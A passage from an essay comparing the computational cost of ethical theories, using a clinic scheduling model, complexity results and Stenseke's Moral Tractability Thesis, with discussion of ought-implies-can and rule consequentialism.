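The theories give very different answers about whom to treat, but computing each answer takes almost the same amount of work. The linear programme for total benefit has four unknowns, two flow equations and one capacity limit. The duty removes one unknown, the share of days on which the clinic defers a patient from B. Concern for the worse-off group instead adds one unknown and two inequalities to the programme for total benefit. In a model with a million states, two actions and ten groups, the programme for total benefit has two million unknowns, and concern for the worst-off group adds one unknown and ten inequalities.

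The theories differ more in the information they require. To obey the duty, the clinic needs to know only which group today's patient belongs to. To maximise total benefit, it must also know how much each group gains from treatment, and to find the worse-off group, it must be able to compare those gains. But justifying the duty might require the same medical facts.

Ethical theories begin to differ in how much computation they need when they apply to every run instead of to averages. The clinic that opens for two days and may treat at most one patient in any run cannot keep the duty never to defer anyone from B, because with probability 1/4 both patients come from B. A weaker duty is to treat at least one patient from B whenever any arrive. The clinic must then defer a patient from A on the first day, in case the next is from B, and must treat a patient from B immediately, in case no other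 patient from B comes. This duty lowers the best expected benefit from 0.9 to $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.6=0.7$.

This policy needs one bit of memory, because on the second day the clinic has to know whether it has already treated someone. If the clinic owes a treatment to each of $n$ named people in every run, it may have to remember which of the $2^n$ possible subsets it has treated. A mobile clinic that owes one visit to each of $n$ villages and has time for only $n$ visits faces the same NP-hard routing problem as the agent that had to visit every town. If it owes each village one visit on average, the duty adds only $n$ linear inequalities.

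| Theory | Applied to averages | Applied to every run |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total benefit | linear programme | the same linear programme |
| Ban on an action in a given state | remove an unknown | remove the same unknown |
| Duty to visit each of $n$ villages | $n$ more inequalities | NP-hard |
| Best outcome for the worse-off of two people | one more unknown, two more inequalities | NP-hard |

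In the last row, the clinic maximises the average, over runs, of the smaller of two people's totals. If it has to divide indivisible treatments of different values between them, it faces the same problem as the two surgeons. Average total benefit is the same whether the clinic adds up the two people's benefits in each run and then averages, or averages each person's benefit and then adds. Utilitarianism is therefore among the theories in the table that need the least computation, contrary to the common view, provided that the clinic's capacity is also a limit on the average over runs.

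### Whether rules and outcomes differ in kind

One could object that these examples leave out a deeper difference, which is that maximising welfare requires forecasts and obeying a rule like "never lie" does not. An agent in an unknown environment can follow such a rule from the first step, but may need millions of samples to learn which policy does the most good.

Psychological experiments seem to support this. Stenseke describes a 2008 study by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which doing a second mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgments about moral dilemmas but not their other judgments. As Stenseke notes, the result does not prove that deontology as a theory takes less computation. People may have learned the rules long before the experiment, as the rule-saving algorithm did, and the study measured only how long it took to apply them.

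Ethical theories differ in how much forecasting they require, but this depends on how far ahead their duties or goals extend, not on whether they are based on rules or outcomes. A duty not to lie concerns only the present action, while a duty to ensure that nobody dies concerns everything that follows. Outcome-based theories vary too, since an agent that considers only the immediate result of its action needs no long forecast. With a discount factor of zero, its planning problem reduces to choosing the best action in each state separately.

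Both kinds of theory can also lead to the same verdicts. In the clinic, "treat everyone from A and nobody from B" is the policy with the highest total benefit, but a manager could also issue it as a rule. Following the rule only requires checking the patient's record, while deriving it requires solving a linear programme. The amount of computation depends on the problem the agent has to solve, and the name of a moral theory doesn't determine that problem.

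For these reasons, the form of the limit predicts the computation needed better than whether the theory is based on duties or outcomes. The common view that duties need less computation is often right about familiar examples, because philosophers' best-known duties tend to ban single actions, while the best-known outcome-based theories tend to require evaluating distant outcomes. But a designer who relies on this view can write a duty that needs a lot of computation, or an objective that needs little, without noticing.

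### Whether cost counts against a theory

Suppose a theory requires an agent to do something that no feasible computation could identify. By the principle that "ought implies can", often attributed to Immanuel Kant, nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the theory seems to be wrong.

The principle applies easily to a shortage of capacity in the clinic. If capacity falls to 0.4, the clinic can't treat every patient from B, because they make up half of all patients, and a linear programme can prove this. Then either the duty needs an exception or the clinic needs more staff.

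Computational limits are less clear, because an agent may be able to perform an action without being able to work out that it is the right one. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder argued in 1997 that this inability matters, using chess as an example. A beginner can physically make each move that would beat the world champion Anatoly Karpov, but it would be odd to say that the beginner can beat Karpov. Similarly, people who cannot identify the actions with the best results arguably cannot follow a theory that requires them to produce those results. A defender of the theory can reply that each action was available, and that ignorance excuses the agent for missing it.

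Many utilitarians avoid the problem by separating a standard of rightness, which determines which actions are right, from a decision procedure, which people should use to decide what to do. Eugene Bales defended this distinction in 1971, and Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick also treated their principle as a standard. A utilitarian can therefore recommend simple rules on the grounds that people do more good by following them than by trying to calculate.

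The standard can still be useful when nobody can compute the best option. Finding the best selection of operations for an eight-hour day is NP-hard, but comparing two selections takes only a short sum. A surgeon can therefore still tell whether a change improves the selection, and a relaxation of the problem can show how much room for improvement is left. The standard offers much less guidance when comparing two options is itself hard, as it can be with chance limits or compact models. A theory's usefulness therefore seems to depend more on how hard it is to compare options than on how hard it is to find the best one.

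Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis states that moral behaviour, problem-solving and cognition are limited by computational tractability. Stenseke proposes that psychologists could use it to rule out models of moral thinking that require unrealistic amounts of computation, and that philosophers could use it to revise theories that are meant to guide action but demand too much calculation. The thesis could also help to decide whether someone who acted wrongly lacked the time, memory or knowledge to do better, which bears on how much to blame them.

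The thesis is most convincing about guidance and blame. A nurse with ten seconds to decide can't solve a large planning problem, whatever its complexity class, and should not be blamed for failing to. But whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time is a poor test of what an agent can do. An exponential search over five options takes only 32 steps, while a polynomial-time method may take years. Stenseke partly addresses this by preferring fixed-parameter tractability, which permits exponential growth in a part of the input that stays small. For example, tracking a clinic's three outstanding promises multiplies the number of states by only eight.

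Tractability is much weaker as an argument about moral truth. A question can have a correct answer even when that answer is hard to find, just as a difficult 3-SAT puzzle either has a solution or does not. Our knowledge of a problem's difficulty also changes. No polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming was known until Khachiyan's proof in 1979, and that proof presumably did not make it more plausible that people ought to maximise total welfare.

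Some ethical theories count the effort of learning or applying a rule when assessing whether it is right. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends a form of rule consequentialism that favours the rules with the best overall results, including the burden of getting people to internalise them. A complicated rule can therefore be wrong because it is too hard to teach. Under Scanlon's contractualism, people may reject a principle because it would burden them, and hours of calculation are a burden. Emergency staff could reasonably reject a principle for allocating beds that takes an hour to apply, even if it would produce slightly better allocations than one they can apply in a minute.
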